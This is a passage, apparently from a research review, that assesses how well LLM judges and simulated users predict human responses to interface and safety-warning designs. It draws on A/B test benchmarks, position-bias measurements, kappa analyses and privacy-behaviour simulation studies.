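The 75% figure probably overstates how reliable preference is as a guide to safety measures. Someone who can't find the checkout button notices the problem and rates the website lower, but someone who accepts a wrong answer about painkillers may leave satisfied because nothing on the screen reveals the mistake. Safety measures also often work by making people do more, which may explain the poor ratings of cognitive forcing functions.

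### Why specialists' lists of problems differ

Specialists can see faults that users never mention. In heuristic evaluation, a common method, a reviewer checks an interface against a short list of design principles, such as keeping users informed. Nielsen and Molich, who developed the method, tested it in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (1990). Individual reviewers found only 20% to 51% of the usability problems, but the combined lists of three to five reviewers included many more.

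Different reviewers also find different problems. Hertzum and Jacobsen (2001), in *The Evaluator Effect*, measured this by comparing reviewers in pairs:

agreement = problems on both lists ÷ problems on either list

Across the 11 studies that Hertzum and Jacobsen examined, average agreement between two reviewers ranged from 5% to 65%. Agreement is the number of problems both reviewers listed divided by the number of different problems they listed between them. For example, if two reviewers each list ten problems and share four, they agree on 4 of 16, or 25%. Both novice and experienced reviewers disagreed, and about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones.

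Professional teams also report mostly different problems when they evaluate the same product. In *Comparative Usability Evaluation* (2004), Molich and colleagues had nine organisations independently evaluate the email service Hotmail. They reported 310 different problems, 232 of which (75%) appeared in only one organisation's report. When Molich and Dumas later had 17 teams evaluate a hotel's website, 205 of the 340 problems (60%) were each reported by only one team.

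The reviewers may still have been right, because a large website can easily have hundreds of real problems and no team will find them all. In the hotel study, eight teams inspected the site themselves and nine tested it with users. Molich and Dumas found no practical difference between the problems the two groups identified, which is encouraging for expert reviews.

Part of the reason may be that a usability test also involves a lot of judgement. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John gave four experienced evaluators the same videotapes of people using a program, and the evaluators had to decide for themselves what counted as a problem. Of the 93 problems they found, 46% were on only one evaluator's list and 20% were on all four. A controlled experiment leaves less room for judgement because the researchers choose the outcome in advance, such as whether someone contacts a pharmacist before taking the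 aspirin.

A reviewer of the painkiller page would probably notice if the warning was too faint to read, and a team should fix that before paying for a test. But the review wouldn't show how many people would take the aspirin, or how much a darker warning would reduce that number.

### Asking experts to predict the result

Experts can also predict what users will do, which is closer to what a designer needs. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes a survey about eight real A/B tests. For each test, people had to say whether version A or version B had done significantly better, or neither had. Anyone who got six right would win a polo shirt.

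More than 200 people replied and none won a shirt, though about four in 200 would have won by guessing at random. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, slightly below the 2.7 expected from random guessing.

The survey probably makes experts look worse at prediction than they are. Kohavi and colleagues created it to convince people that they were bad at predicting the results of experiments, so the researchers had good reason to choose experiments with surprising results. But other evidence in their paper points the same way. When the property site MSN Real Estate tested six designs for a search box, only 3 of 21 people had guessed the winner, about as many as would be expected by chance. Across well-run experiments at Microsoft, only about a third of the ideas improved the measure they were meant to improve. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments,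 describes a case where staff underrated a good idea. Staff at Microsoft's search engine Bing gave a change to the layout of headlines such a low priority that it waited more than six months, and it then proved to be Bing's best idea for raising revenue.

Expert advice is sometimes right. Usability specialists had long recommended labeling buttons with a word for the action they perform. When Microsoft replaced the magnifying glass on its MSN search button with "Search", "Go" or "Explore", all three words did better than the icon, and "Search" increased the number of searches by 1.23%.

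People also predict better in larger collections of guesses. GoodUI's *Beyond Opinions About Opinions* analyses 70,149 guesses from a website where visitors predict which of two designs won an A/B test. They were right about 59% of the time, against 50% for chance. Students on Kohavi's course also beat chance, getting 48% right on questions with three possible answers. Accuracy on the website ranged from about 13% to 94% depending on the test, so nearly everyone guessed wrong on a few tests. GoodUI sells access to test results, and some visitors may have recognised well-known cases, but with so many guesses the result is unlikely to be luck.

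Predictions that are right more often than chance aren't always useful. In GoodUI's *Experiment Estimation Study*, more than 100 professionals estimated the size of the effects in 13 A/B tests. They got the direction right about 64% of the time, but predicting a positive effect every time would have scored 77%, because 10 of the 13 effects were positive. The typical estimate was off by 2.7 percentage points, which is larger than most of the true effects. Years of experience made little difference.

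### When forecasters did well

People's forecasts can be more accurate than a small experiment. A journal article reported that rounding the corners of a button raised clicks by 55%, based on fewer than 1,000 visits. In *A/B Testing Throwdown*, Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer invited people to predict what would happen when two Norwegian shopping sites tested the same idea on about two million users per version. Of the 115 forecasts, 20 were exactly zero and 30 were above zero but no higher than 0.5%. The measured increase was 0.56%, which was not statistically significant. The forecasters did have a useful hint, because the organisers had said beforehand that they suspected the published figure was highly exaggerated.

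In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2018) had academics forecast how hard people would work at a dull typing task under 15 incentives. The average forecast came close to the real results and was more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. Experts were better than non-experts at predicting how hard people would work, but no better at ranking the incentives.

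DellaVigna and Pope later asked 70 behavioural experts how much the results would change if the experiment's design changed. Pope described the experts' record as mixed "at best", according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why experts are often bad predicting test results*. That is discouraging for using expert forecasts to judge whether a finding from one chatbot or group of users will hold for another.

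Forecasters have also struggled to pick the best of many options. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021), Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes to encourage exercise among more than 61,000 gym members, and independent forecasters failed to predict which would work best. In another large experiment by Milkman, nearly 690,000 pharmacy customers received either one of 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination or no message. The most effective set told people that a vaccine was "waiting for you", which neither experts nor members of the public had expected to work best. The messages used various psychological ideas but were all short texts, much like 22 candidate wordings for a warning.

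### What a model judge learns from human opinions

Developers often improve a model judge by tuning it to agree with human ratings. This can make the judge a better substitute for the raters, but the raters' own accuracy limits how well it can then predict behaviour. Suppose that people prefer the design that works better in 75% of comparisons, as in Nielsen and Levy's collection, and that a judge agrees with people's preferences 80% of the time. If the judge's disagreements have nothing to do with which design works better, it picks the better design when it and the raters are both right, or when both are wrong in ways that cancel out:

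0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.65

The judge would be right 65% of the time, and a judge that copied the raters perfectly would be right 75% of the time. The two starting figures come from different kinds of task, so this is only an illustration.

An AI judge could do better than the human raters if it disagreed with them mainly when they were wrong, but tuning it to match their ratings discourages that disagreement. In the nutrition experiment, most people making decisions preferred the ingredient lists, so tuning would penalize a judge for choosing the pictures, even though the pictures helped people catch errors.

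Two experts critiquing the same interface may share only a quarter of their findings, so a model that reproduces one expert's list has learned which problems that person tends to notice. A model whose list differs may have found real problems that the expert missed. Combining several reviewers' lists makes a fairer target, but a list of faults still doesn't measure what users do.

Collecting more opinions helps only if people make different mistakes. In the estimation study, GoodUI found that averaging five people's guesses reduced the typical error from about 2.8 points to 2.3, and adding more people brought no further gain. The guesses were too optimistic on average, and combining more of them didn't change that. Similarly, 15 specialists recruited by Dooskin agreed fairly well about which web pages would win A/B tests, yet did no better than chance. A judge trained on thousands of such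 ratings would have consistent training data but wouldn't learn which page works.

A judge tuned on ratings can still help with questions about what people like. Users may switch off a warning that irritates them, as many can with permission prompts in coding agents, so a team has good reason to ask how annoying a design is as well as whether it prevents harm.

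## How well model judges predict human responses to interfaces

Researchers can check a model judge against pairs of designs whose results they already know. Companies that run A/B tests have many such pairs and publish a few. *Do MLLMs Capture How Interfaces Guide User Behavior?* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced WiserUI-Bench, a test built from 300 pairs collected from GoodUI and two similar websites. In each pair, one version had led more real users to act, for example by signing up or buying something. The researchers showed models screenshots of both versions and asked which was more effective.

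GPT-4o chose the winner 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But its choices depended heavily on which screenshot came first.

### Position bias

Jeon and colleagues showed GPT-4o every pair of designs in both orders. The model chose the winning design 88% of the time when that design was the second image, but only 32% when it was the first. This is position bias, a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the prompt. Averaging over the two orders hides the bias, since a model that always chose the second image would still score 50%.

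A stricter measure counts a pair as correct only if the model picks the winner in both orders. Random guessing would score 25% (½ × ½), and GPT-4o scored 30%.

In the published figures, GPT-4o was right on 88.3% of pairs when the winner came second and on 30.1% in both orders. Subtracting leaves 58.2% of pairs where it was right only when the winner came second, which means it chose the second image both times. The table applies the same subtraction to other models. Because GPT-4o and o1, an early reasoning model, are old, the table also includes two later models that *PerceptUI* (Bougie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested on the same pairs.

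| Model | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Choice changed with the order | Share right when the choice didn't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| o1 | 16% | 1% | 83% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 31% | 7% | 62% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26% | 14% | 60% | 66% |

The later models were hardly better than GPT-4o and still changed their choice on about six pairs in ten. The last column suggests that a team could run each pair in both orders, discard the verdicts that flip, and trust the rest somewhat more.

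That column may overstate the models' accuracy. Published collections of A/B tests mostly contain cases where the new version won. Dooskin estimates that always choosing the new version would be right in about 75% to 85% of these cases. If WiserUI-Bench is similar, a model could do this well just by recognising which design looks newer. The companies also published these results online, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

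GPT-4o did worst on changes to the layout, meaning the structures that group items on a page and guide attention. It was consistently right on 18% of layout pairs, compared with 31% of pairs that changed buttons or other controls. There were only 49 layout pairs, so the 18% figure is rough. Safety designers may most need help with layout, though, since almost all of the improvement in Chrome's SSL warning came from its design rather than its wording.

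Jeon and colleagues also tried having the model argue both sides before deciding. One round of debate raised the share of pairs that GPT-4o got right in both orders from 30% to 39%. By the same subtraction, the share it got wrong in both orders doubled from 10% to 20%. Its choices became more consistent, but its average accuracy stayed at about 60%. After three rounds, most of the gain in consistency had disappeared.

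The models were much better at explaining a result than at predicting it. When the researchers told o1 which version had won, it came up with 64% of the reasons given by design experts, who also knew the winner. So a convincing explanation from a judge is poor evidence that it could have predicted the result.

Bougie and colleagues trained a model to predict human responses and report an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 62% for GPT-5. But their figures are inconsistent. They report that the model was right on 62.1% of pairs when they were shown in one order and 86.4% when the order was reversed. It must therefore have been right in both orders on at least 48.5% of pairs, yet they give this figure as 44.3%. The improvement may be real, but it needs to be rechecked.

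Position bias also occurs outside pictures of interfaces, and its direction varies. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that twelve judges of text tended to favour the first answer, and kept their verdict in only 65% of comparisons when the order changed. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a model choosing between images picked the first one in 52% of cases, compared with the 28% expected if it had no preference for position. The researchers had replaced the images' letter labels with meaningless codes, so the labels weren't the cause.

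Order bias also differs between models. In *Squoosh Bench* (Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same verdict in both orders for 53% of web page comparisons and Qwen3 Next for 83%. No single correction would work for every judge, but running both orders stops either design from benefiting from its position. This doubles the number of model calls and leaves many pairs without a verdict.

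### Why scores within one point can mean little

A judge can also predict people's ratings of a design rather than their behaviour. Luera and colleagues compared models' ratings with those of online workers on their nine statements, each scored from 1 to 7. They later dropped the six screens they had made themselves, leaving 24 professional designs, mostly landing pages, receipts and catalogues. They ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 ten times on each question and took the median score.

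Between 72% and 77% of the models' scores were within one point of people's, but a program that answered 6 to everything would also be within one point of most people's ratings. People's average rating was 6.1 and their ratings typically varied by about a point, so most must have been 5, 6 or 7. People's averages for the nine statements ranged from 5.81 to 6.34, so the same program would miss none of them by more than 0.34. Llama missed the average for how interesting the screens were by 1.32.

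A designer usually needs to know which screen people will rate higher. The results for Claude show how different that can be from getting the average right:

| Statement | People's average | Claude's average | Correlation across screens | Pairs ranked as people ranked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appears trustworthy | 6.34 | 6.42 | 0.10 | 62% |
| Is interesting | 5.82 | 5.10 | 0.85 | 78% |
| Looks easy to use | 6.21 | 6.89 | −0.05 | 47% |

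Claude's average trustworthiness rating was very close to people's, but it could barely tell which screens people trusted more. The other two models' ratings had correlations of 0.21 and 0.40 with people's on this statement, and with so few screens, none of the three correlations was statistically significant. Claude underestimated how interesting people found the screens but ranked them well. On ease of use, it neither matched people's average rating nor ranked the screens well, which is a problem when testing whether users will find the button that calls a pharmacist.

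The models' scores also tended to vary less than people's, although GPT-4o varied more than people did on some statements. For trustworthiness, the standard deviation was between 0.57 and 0.72 for the models and 1.01 for people. Part of the difference comes from the method, because taking the median of ten scores removes variation, while the human figure includes disagreements about the same screen. One score per screen can't show that a minority of people reacted differently. A safety team may care most about that minority, such as the few people who would take the wrong pill despite a warning that works for the average reader.

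The models did better when people saw a large difference between two screens. GPT-4o and Claude were right slightly more than half the time on the closest pairs, but about 90% of the time on the pairs furthest apart. Llama was right only about 60% of the time even on those.

The models' poor results on close pairs are partly due to noise in the human responses. After exclusions, each screen had an average of about 390 responses, so a difference of less than roughly 0.15 points between two screens could be chance, which a judge can't be expected to predict. But many design decisions are between close alternatives, such as two wordings of the same footer, and a judge that can only reject very bad screens won't help much with those.

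### Newer judges and professional designers

The newest judges agree with designers fairly often. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), eleven AI models designed app screens, and professional designers compared the results without knowing which model had made them. Three judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored the same designs against 22 written criteria. The designers preferred the higher-scoring design in 77% of comparisons.

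When Huang and colleagues ranked the eleven models by the quality of their designs, the judges and the designers put the same four models at the top, in the same order, and the same two at the bottom. They disagreed only about the order of the middle five, whose designs had won between 46.8% and 49.5% of their comparisons. Like the older judges, these judges agreed with people more when the differences in quality were large.

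*UXBench* (2026) similarly concluded that AI scores for repaired web pages were good enough for rough screening, but its researchers still wanted human ratings to separate close results. Agreement with designers was much lower in *TASTE* (2026), a test of AI-made graphic design. Judges with publicly available weights matched the majority of five designers in 51% to 54% of comparisons (chance was 50%). The figure rose to between 55% and 66% when the researchers counted only verdicts that stayed the same after the two designs were shown in the opposite order.

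A judge may predict people's preferences better if it can use the page instead of just reading its code. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interaction-as-a-Judge* with 6,858 pairs of AI-built websites. For each pair, a person had tried both sites for at least a minute and voted for one. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with 65.6% of the votes from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot as well, and 69.1% with a record of an agent clicking around the site. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no clear gain from either addition.

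The extra evidence helped one judge a little. It might matter more for a safety measure such as a forced pause, which a judge can hardly assess without seeing it happen. But the people in these studies chose the site or design they liked better, and people can prefer an interface that makes them worse at catching errors.

### When 76% accuracy is worse than a fixed answer

Dooskin tested a model judge against what users did in 330 A/B tests from the files of a company that improves websites. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, compared screenshots of the original and new pages. It voted 16 to 20 times on each test, with the image order balanced across votes.

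The new version had won 76% of the tests in the files, so a judge could score 76% without looking at the pages. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. One small group of 33 tests shows why the correction matters:

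| | Original won | New version won |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose the original | 0 | 6 |
| Judge chose the new version | 2 | 25 |

The judge was right 25 times out of 33, or 75.8%. To work out chance agreement, suppose that the judge had made the same number of choices of each kind but scattered them at random. Both the judge and the result would favour the new version in 27/33 × 31/33 of cases, and both would favour the original in 6/33 × 2/33. Together these come to 78.0%, which gives:

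kappa = (0.758 − 0.780) ÷ (1 − 0.780) = −0.10

A rule of always choosing the new version would have been right in 93.9% of tests. Its kappa would be 0, because it gives no information about which tests the original page won. The judge did worse than this rule. It chose the original in six tests, all of which the new version won, and it missed both tests that the original won.

Across all 330 tests, the judge's kappa was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.25), which is probably better than chance, but not by much. Many of the recorded winners were also doubtful, since 44% came from tests that showed no statistically significant difference when Dooskin recalculated the results. On the 150 significant tests, kappa was 0.11, and the confidence interval included zero.

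A stronger model didn't help. On 159 of the tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.18 and the cheaper Flash had 0.21. Given the uncertainty in that difference, Pro could be slightly better than Flash, but not much better. Rewriting the prompt didn't help either, and neither did a simple rule based on which kinds of change had usually won before.

Stronger models do seem to agree more closely with people's opinions. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether suggested changes would improve an interface, and its kappa with the majority of human votes was 0.40. An instruction to judge more conservatively raised this to 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. The researchers put agreement among people at 0.72. A team that tracked only agreement with raters might assume that its judge was also getting better at predicting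 behaviour, but Gemini's upgrade did not improve those predictions.

### A confidence filter that didn't hold up

A weak judge could still be useful if we could tell when it was likely to be right. Dooskin ignored tests where the judge's votes were closely split. When it required at least an 80–20 split, the judge gave an answer on 49% of tests, and its kappa on the significant ones rose to 0.31. This was one of four settings Dooskin tried, so some of the improvement may have been luck.

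The follow-up applied a stricter rule, that every vote had to agree, to 109 tests that Dooskin hadn't used to develop the filter. The rule selected the 33 tests in the worked example, where kappa was −0.10, compared with about 0.35 under the same rule on the earlier tests.

That doesn't prove the filter is useless. The original page won only two of the 33 tests, so a couple of different results would have changed kappa a lot, and Dooskin had calculated in advance that a convincing test would need about 140 confident answers. But a company shouldn't use a filter that has failed its only independent test to choose which safety warning to release.

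The judge was consistent across runs, and all 31 of the confident answers it had given on the same tests in an earlier run matched the later ones. A team that checked the judge only by rerunning it would have seen perfect agreement and missed that its answers were worse than a fixed rule's.

Dooskin's fifteen human specialists, all with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, did no better. They looked at 50 of the significant tests, half won by the original and half by the new version, and were right 48.5% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50, and the answers they felt most confident about were no more accurate. This fits Kohavi's survey, in which experts also failed to beat chance. A judge that can't predict these results from screenshots may be no worse than the expert a team would otherwise have asked, but a team that needs the right answer can't rely on either.

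Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells predictions of this kind. Most of these results are bad for its product, which makes them easier to believe. But Squoosh also has a reason to show that ordinary models do badly, because it has trained its own model on records of people browsing. Pasula and colleagues, who also work at Squoosh, reported 84% accuracy for that model in November 2026.

In that later study, the three general-purpose models also did better than a fixed answer. For each of 318 tests, they chose between a win for the original, a win for the new version and no clear result. They were right in 51% to 62% of the tests, while always choosing the new version would have been right in 43%. They received details of each experiment as well as the pages, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that they were better at reading the designs. Still, Dooskin's low kappa doesn't establish a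 permanent limit on what general models can do.

### Why more judges don't fix a shared mistake

Taking a vote among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and judges of web pages seem to make the same ones. Dooskin found a kappa of 0.74 between Flash and Pro, and 0.88 between two prompts for Flash, but each judge's kappa with the real results was only about 0.2.

The most likely explanation is that the models have learned the same conventional wisdom about web design. In one test, all 36 votes from two runs favoured an interactive introduction that drew users in gradually, but the plain sign-up form won. The fifteen specialists also agreed with each other much more than with the results, with an average kappa of 0.53 between them, so people can share mistaken assumptions too.

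A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much a group of judges is worth:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this calculation to nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones. With the same correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

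The nine models' combined votes were right 72.0% of the time, while the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimated that the combined votes would have been right about 94% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

These were text tasks, and the correlation could be different for interfaces, but Dooskin found a similar figure for web pages, where 16 votes from one judge gave about as much information as two independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges of text were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove their shared errors. When Dooskin required both Flash and Pro to be unanimous, kappa rose to 0.39 on the one-fifth of tests that remained, but this result also lacked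 an independent check.

Shared assumptions are harder to deal with than position bias. A team can find an unstable verdict by swapping two images, but comparing the judges' answers won't reveal a belief they all hold. If every judge believed that people obey warnings written in plain language, a panel of a hundred would confidently prefer the simpler text that Google wrote for Chrome, even though that text raised adherence by only about one percentage point in the old design. Only data from users could show that the panel had overestimated the text's effect.

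### What sales tests can reveal about safety

The A/B tests in these studies mostly measured sign-ups, purchases and similar actions, which arguably have little to do with safety. A shop wants more people to press a button, but a safety measure has to limit both overreliance and underreliance, and a single count of clicks can't capture both. Many safety measures also work by adding effort, whereas sales pages often do better when they remove it. A judge that has learned to favour easy pages might therefore be even worse at predicting how people respond to a forced pause than to a checkout page.

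Model judges could also do better on safety measures than on sales pages. Two professionally made sales pages are often so similar that experts can't predict which will perform better either, whereas some safety measures have very large effects. Chrome's new design, for example, raised adherence by 26 percentage points. Judges do better when two designs differ greatly, so they may be able to detect a change like that. They may also have learned more from research on warnings than from marketing advice.

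The sales results are still relevant to safety, because sales and safety both depend on whether people notice a message and act on it. If a model judge can't reliably predict which layout will get more people to press "Sign up", a team needs a reason to believe it can predict which will get more people to press "Call a pharmacist". Sales tests are, if anything, an easier case in one respect, because a sale can happen on the first visit, while a warning may have to keep working after dozens of visits.

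These studies are a good reason to doubt a model judge's verdict on a close choice between two warnings, but they don't show how often the verdict would be wrong. To measure that, judges could compare old warnings whose results are already known. But Google published the results of its Chrome experiments in 2015, and a model may have memorized them. A fair test would need unpublished results, which the companies that run warning experiments are best placed to provide.

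## How well simulated users reproduce human behaviour

In 2026, several research groups checked simulated users' actions against what people did in the same situation. None of them tested warning banners or forced pauses, so the closest evidence for safety interfaces comes from studies of how people rely on AI answers and respond to privacy notices.

A simulator's error means little without a baseline. The fairest baseline is the difference between two groups of real people in the same test, since they never behave identically. A lower baseline is the error from a simple assumption, such as that the design makes no difference. A simulator that is no more accurate than that assumption isn't worth running.

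### Relying on a confident answer

Rel-A.I., an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, showed 50 people questions from five subjects, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer. Those words expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty. Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI's hidden answer or look up the answer themselves. In college mathematics, they relied on the AI 90% of the time after strong wording and 15% after weak wording.

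In October 2026, Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to simulated users built from seven open-weight models, with openings such as "I'm certain it's" and "I'm not sure it's". They had some models state a decision, and for others they recorded the probability of each option. The table shows results for college mathematics, as probabilities for Mistral Small and Qwen 72B and as shares of decisions for the other two models.

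| Certainty of the wording | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B | Phi 3.5 mini | Qwen 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 43% | 55% | 95% | 0% |
| Moderate | 59% | 35% | 49% | 95% | 0% |
| Weak | 15% | 14% | 1% | 83% | 0% |

Phi relied on nearly everything, and Qwen 0.5B looked everything up. Mistral Small was the most accurate of the four models tested by probability, but its results differed from the human figure by an average of 22.5 percentage points across the 15 combinations of subject and wording.

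Mistral Small relied more on confident answers than on hesitant ones in every subject, as people did, so a designer could have used it to predict which wording people would follow more often. But it greatly underestimated the size of the effect. Averaged over the five subjects, switching from hesitant to confident wording raised people's reliance by 77 points and Mistral Small's by 32.

The subject of the question had a much smaller effect on people. After strong wording, for example, they relied on the AI about 7 points more in college mathematics than in law. Mistral Small's average error on differences like this was 8.3 points. Wang and Hu calculated that repeating the human experiment would have given an error of about 3.5 points, and assuming that the subject made no difference would have given 4.6. Qwen 0.5B never relied on any answer, so it showed no differences between subjects and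 its error was also 4.6 points, lower than Mistral Small's.

The researchers gave some simulated users personas that varied in how familiar they were with trivia, how often they checked answers and how much they used chat assistants. With these personas, Phi's average error on reliance rates fell from 37.8 points to 20.0, but its error on the differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2. A tester who adjusted the personas until the overall level of reliance looked realistic could therefore have made the comparisons between conditions less accurate.

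The models were older and fairly small, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and a current frontier model might do much better. The human figures are imprecise because they come from only 50 people, and most of the differences between subjects could be chance. Chance can't explain the error on wording, where the human effect was very large. Both experiments varied the wording of an answer that everyone had to read, so they don't show whether a simulated user can predict what people will overlook.

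### Privacy and security decisions

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests based on 15 published studies of people. Four tests compare answers to questionnaires about attitudes. Fifteen check what the researchers call coherence, for example whether simulated people who worry more about privacy also see more risk, as real people do. The other eleven test behaviour and are the most useful here, because each changes one feature of a situation and measures what people do differently. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, each averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100.

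That sounds as if the models were a little over half right. On the behaviour tests, though, a simulator that completely ignores the change scores 50. The score depends on a ratio:

r = how often simulated users do something in the condition where real people did it more ÷ how often they do it in the other condition

score = 50 × r, if r is 1 or less

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r) ÷ ln(100), if r is more than 1 (ratios above 100 count as 100)

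| Ratio | Score | What the simulated users did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | Reacted in the wrong direction |
| 1 | 50 | Didn't react |
| 1.4 | 54 | Did it 40% more often |
| 10 | 75 | Did it ten times as often |
| 63 | 95 | Did it 63 times as often |

The formula does not include the size of the effect on people. Suppose that 70% of people disclose a secret on one page and 50% on another. A simulation that reproduced those figures exactly would have a ratio of 1.4 and score 54, while one that exaggerated the ratio to 63 would score 95. The median score on the behaviour tests was 51.5, a ratio of about 1.15, so in half of the results the simulated users either reacted in the wrong direction or changed their behaviour by no more than about 15%.

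One of the tests is close to an interface experiment. In the original study, people disclosed more sensitive information on a casual-looking web page than on a professional-looking one. Li and colleagues showed the models a picture of each page and asked whether they would answer honestly, skip the question or lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 when given only a person's age, sex, education and income, so its simulated users must have disclosed about 11 times as often on the casual page. It scored 1 when given life stories written with the scenario in mind, which means its users disclosed almost 50 times as often on the professional page. The model and the pages were the same both times, but a team using the second set of personas would have confidently picked the wrong design.

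Another test measured whether a link to a privacy policy makes people more willing to sign up with their real details. With personas that described a general attitude to privacy, at least 99 of 100 simulated users gave false information whether or not the link was there. With personas written for the scenario, all 100 gave false information without the link and 21 did with it. The researchers describe the second result as close to the published effect, but their formula would give this result the maximum score even if the link had only a small effect on people.

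In the original control paradox study, people disclosed more when they could decide afterwards which of their answers to publish. Some simulated users disclosed less. It's hard to tell how many, because the paper's appendix inverts the disclosure ratio, dividing disclosure under low control by disclosure under high control. If the researchers calculated it that way, a simulator that reproduced the paradox would have lost points for doing so.

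Li and colleagues also report that some combinations of model, persona and prompt scored above 95, including on behaviour tests. Their example is GPT-5's score of 96.7 on a coherence test, which compares relationships between questionnaire answers. That is a good result, and the test's formula penalises distance from the human figures. On a behaviour test, however, a score that high would mean a ratio of more than 63 to 1, which would usually indicate exaggeration.

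The choice of tests also limits what the benchmark can show about warnings. The researchers left out studies that depended on physical surroundings, sensory manipulation or long-term logs, because a text or image prompt can't reproduce them. This excludes much of the research on whether people notice a message and how they respond after seeing it for months. Simulated users also chose from a numbered list of actions. In a test about personalised adverts, opening the browser's advert settings was one of two options, so no simulated user could forget that those settings existed.

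The researchers also favoured studies that other scientists had widely cited or replicated. Some of these results may have been in the models' training data, but if so, that didn't help the larger models much. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average of the twelve models, and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini scored more than 10 points higher. A prompt telling the models to weigh convenience, trust and risk as ordinary people do raised behaviour scores by about 3 points.

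A simulation can also get a group's average right but be wrong about most of its members. *PRIVACYSIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine more recent models could predict 1,000 real people's answers to questions about sharing data with AI systems. The models were given some or all of each person's demographics, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 23% of the time, since most questions had four or five possible answers.

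A designer usually needs to know how many people will heed a warning, not which ones, so 40% accuracy on individuals isn't necessarily a serious problem. It is more worrying that people with the most experience of AI were the hardest to simulate, because they may make up a large share of a chatbot's regular users.

### Where people click first

In a first-click test, people see a picture of a page, read a task and click where they would start. *What Would GPT Click* compares GPT-4.1 with 3,431 participants from twelve existing studies of this kind, which had 45 tasks in total. Most tested websites, and the others tested mobile apps and diagrams. The studies came from customers of UXtweak, a company that sells user testing. The paper declares no competing interests, but all three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, so they have a commercial reason to prefer results that show a need for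 human participants.

The researchers described each study's participants to the model and asked it to predict how the whole group's clicks would be distributed. The model couldn't reliably give the position of a button in the picture, so the researchers also gave it a list of the places it could click. This meant the model didn't have to find the button, which is the step where safety measures often fail.

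GPT-4.1's most popular choice matched people's in 71% of tasks, but its overall distribution of clicks differed significantly from theirs in 53%. The 53% figure is hard to interpret by itself because statistical significance depends partly on sample size. The average distance between the two distributions is a better guide. It was 0.48 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The researchers didn't report how far apart two groups of people would have been on this scale.

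At 71%, the simulation is a useful, though unreliable, guide to where most people will click, but safety teams are often more interested in the people who click somewhere else. Real users clicked on an average of 9.0 different places per task, compared with 5.4 in the simulation, and the model often left out the second or third most common place. It tended to miss the clicks of people who misread a label or opened the contact page because they couldn't find what they needed. On the painkiller page, these might be the people who miss the pharmacist's number.

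Simulating people one at a time made the results worse. Each simulated person had their own profile, but nearly all of them clicked in the same place, and the distribution of clicks differed from the human one in 96% of tasks. The newer GPT-5.2 spread its clicks more widely, over an average of 6.5 places with reasoning on, but didn't match people's clicks significantly better. Some of the extra clicks landed in places that people had ignored.

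The simulated users also said yes too often to follow-up questions about whether they had noticed a piece of information. A team that asked simulated users whether they had seen a safety notice could be falsely reassured in the same way.

Predicting a whole sequence of actions is harder still. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used records of 31,865 online shopping sessions to test whether models could generate each shopper's actions step by step. Models given only a prompt were right 11.9% of the time, and training a small model on shoppers' clicks raised this to 17.3%. A perfect score is impossible because two people in the same position often do different things, and a simulator could get many individual steps wrong and still predict how many people would buy. But with accuracy this low, a simulated session isn't reliable evidence of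 how a customer would move through a site.

### Conversations with an AI agent

Developers often test conversational AI agents with simulated users. One popular test, τ-bench, gives a simulated customer a goal, such as returning an order, and checks whether a customer-service agent completes it correctly. Two groups of researchers replaced the simulated customers with people.

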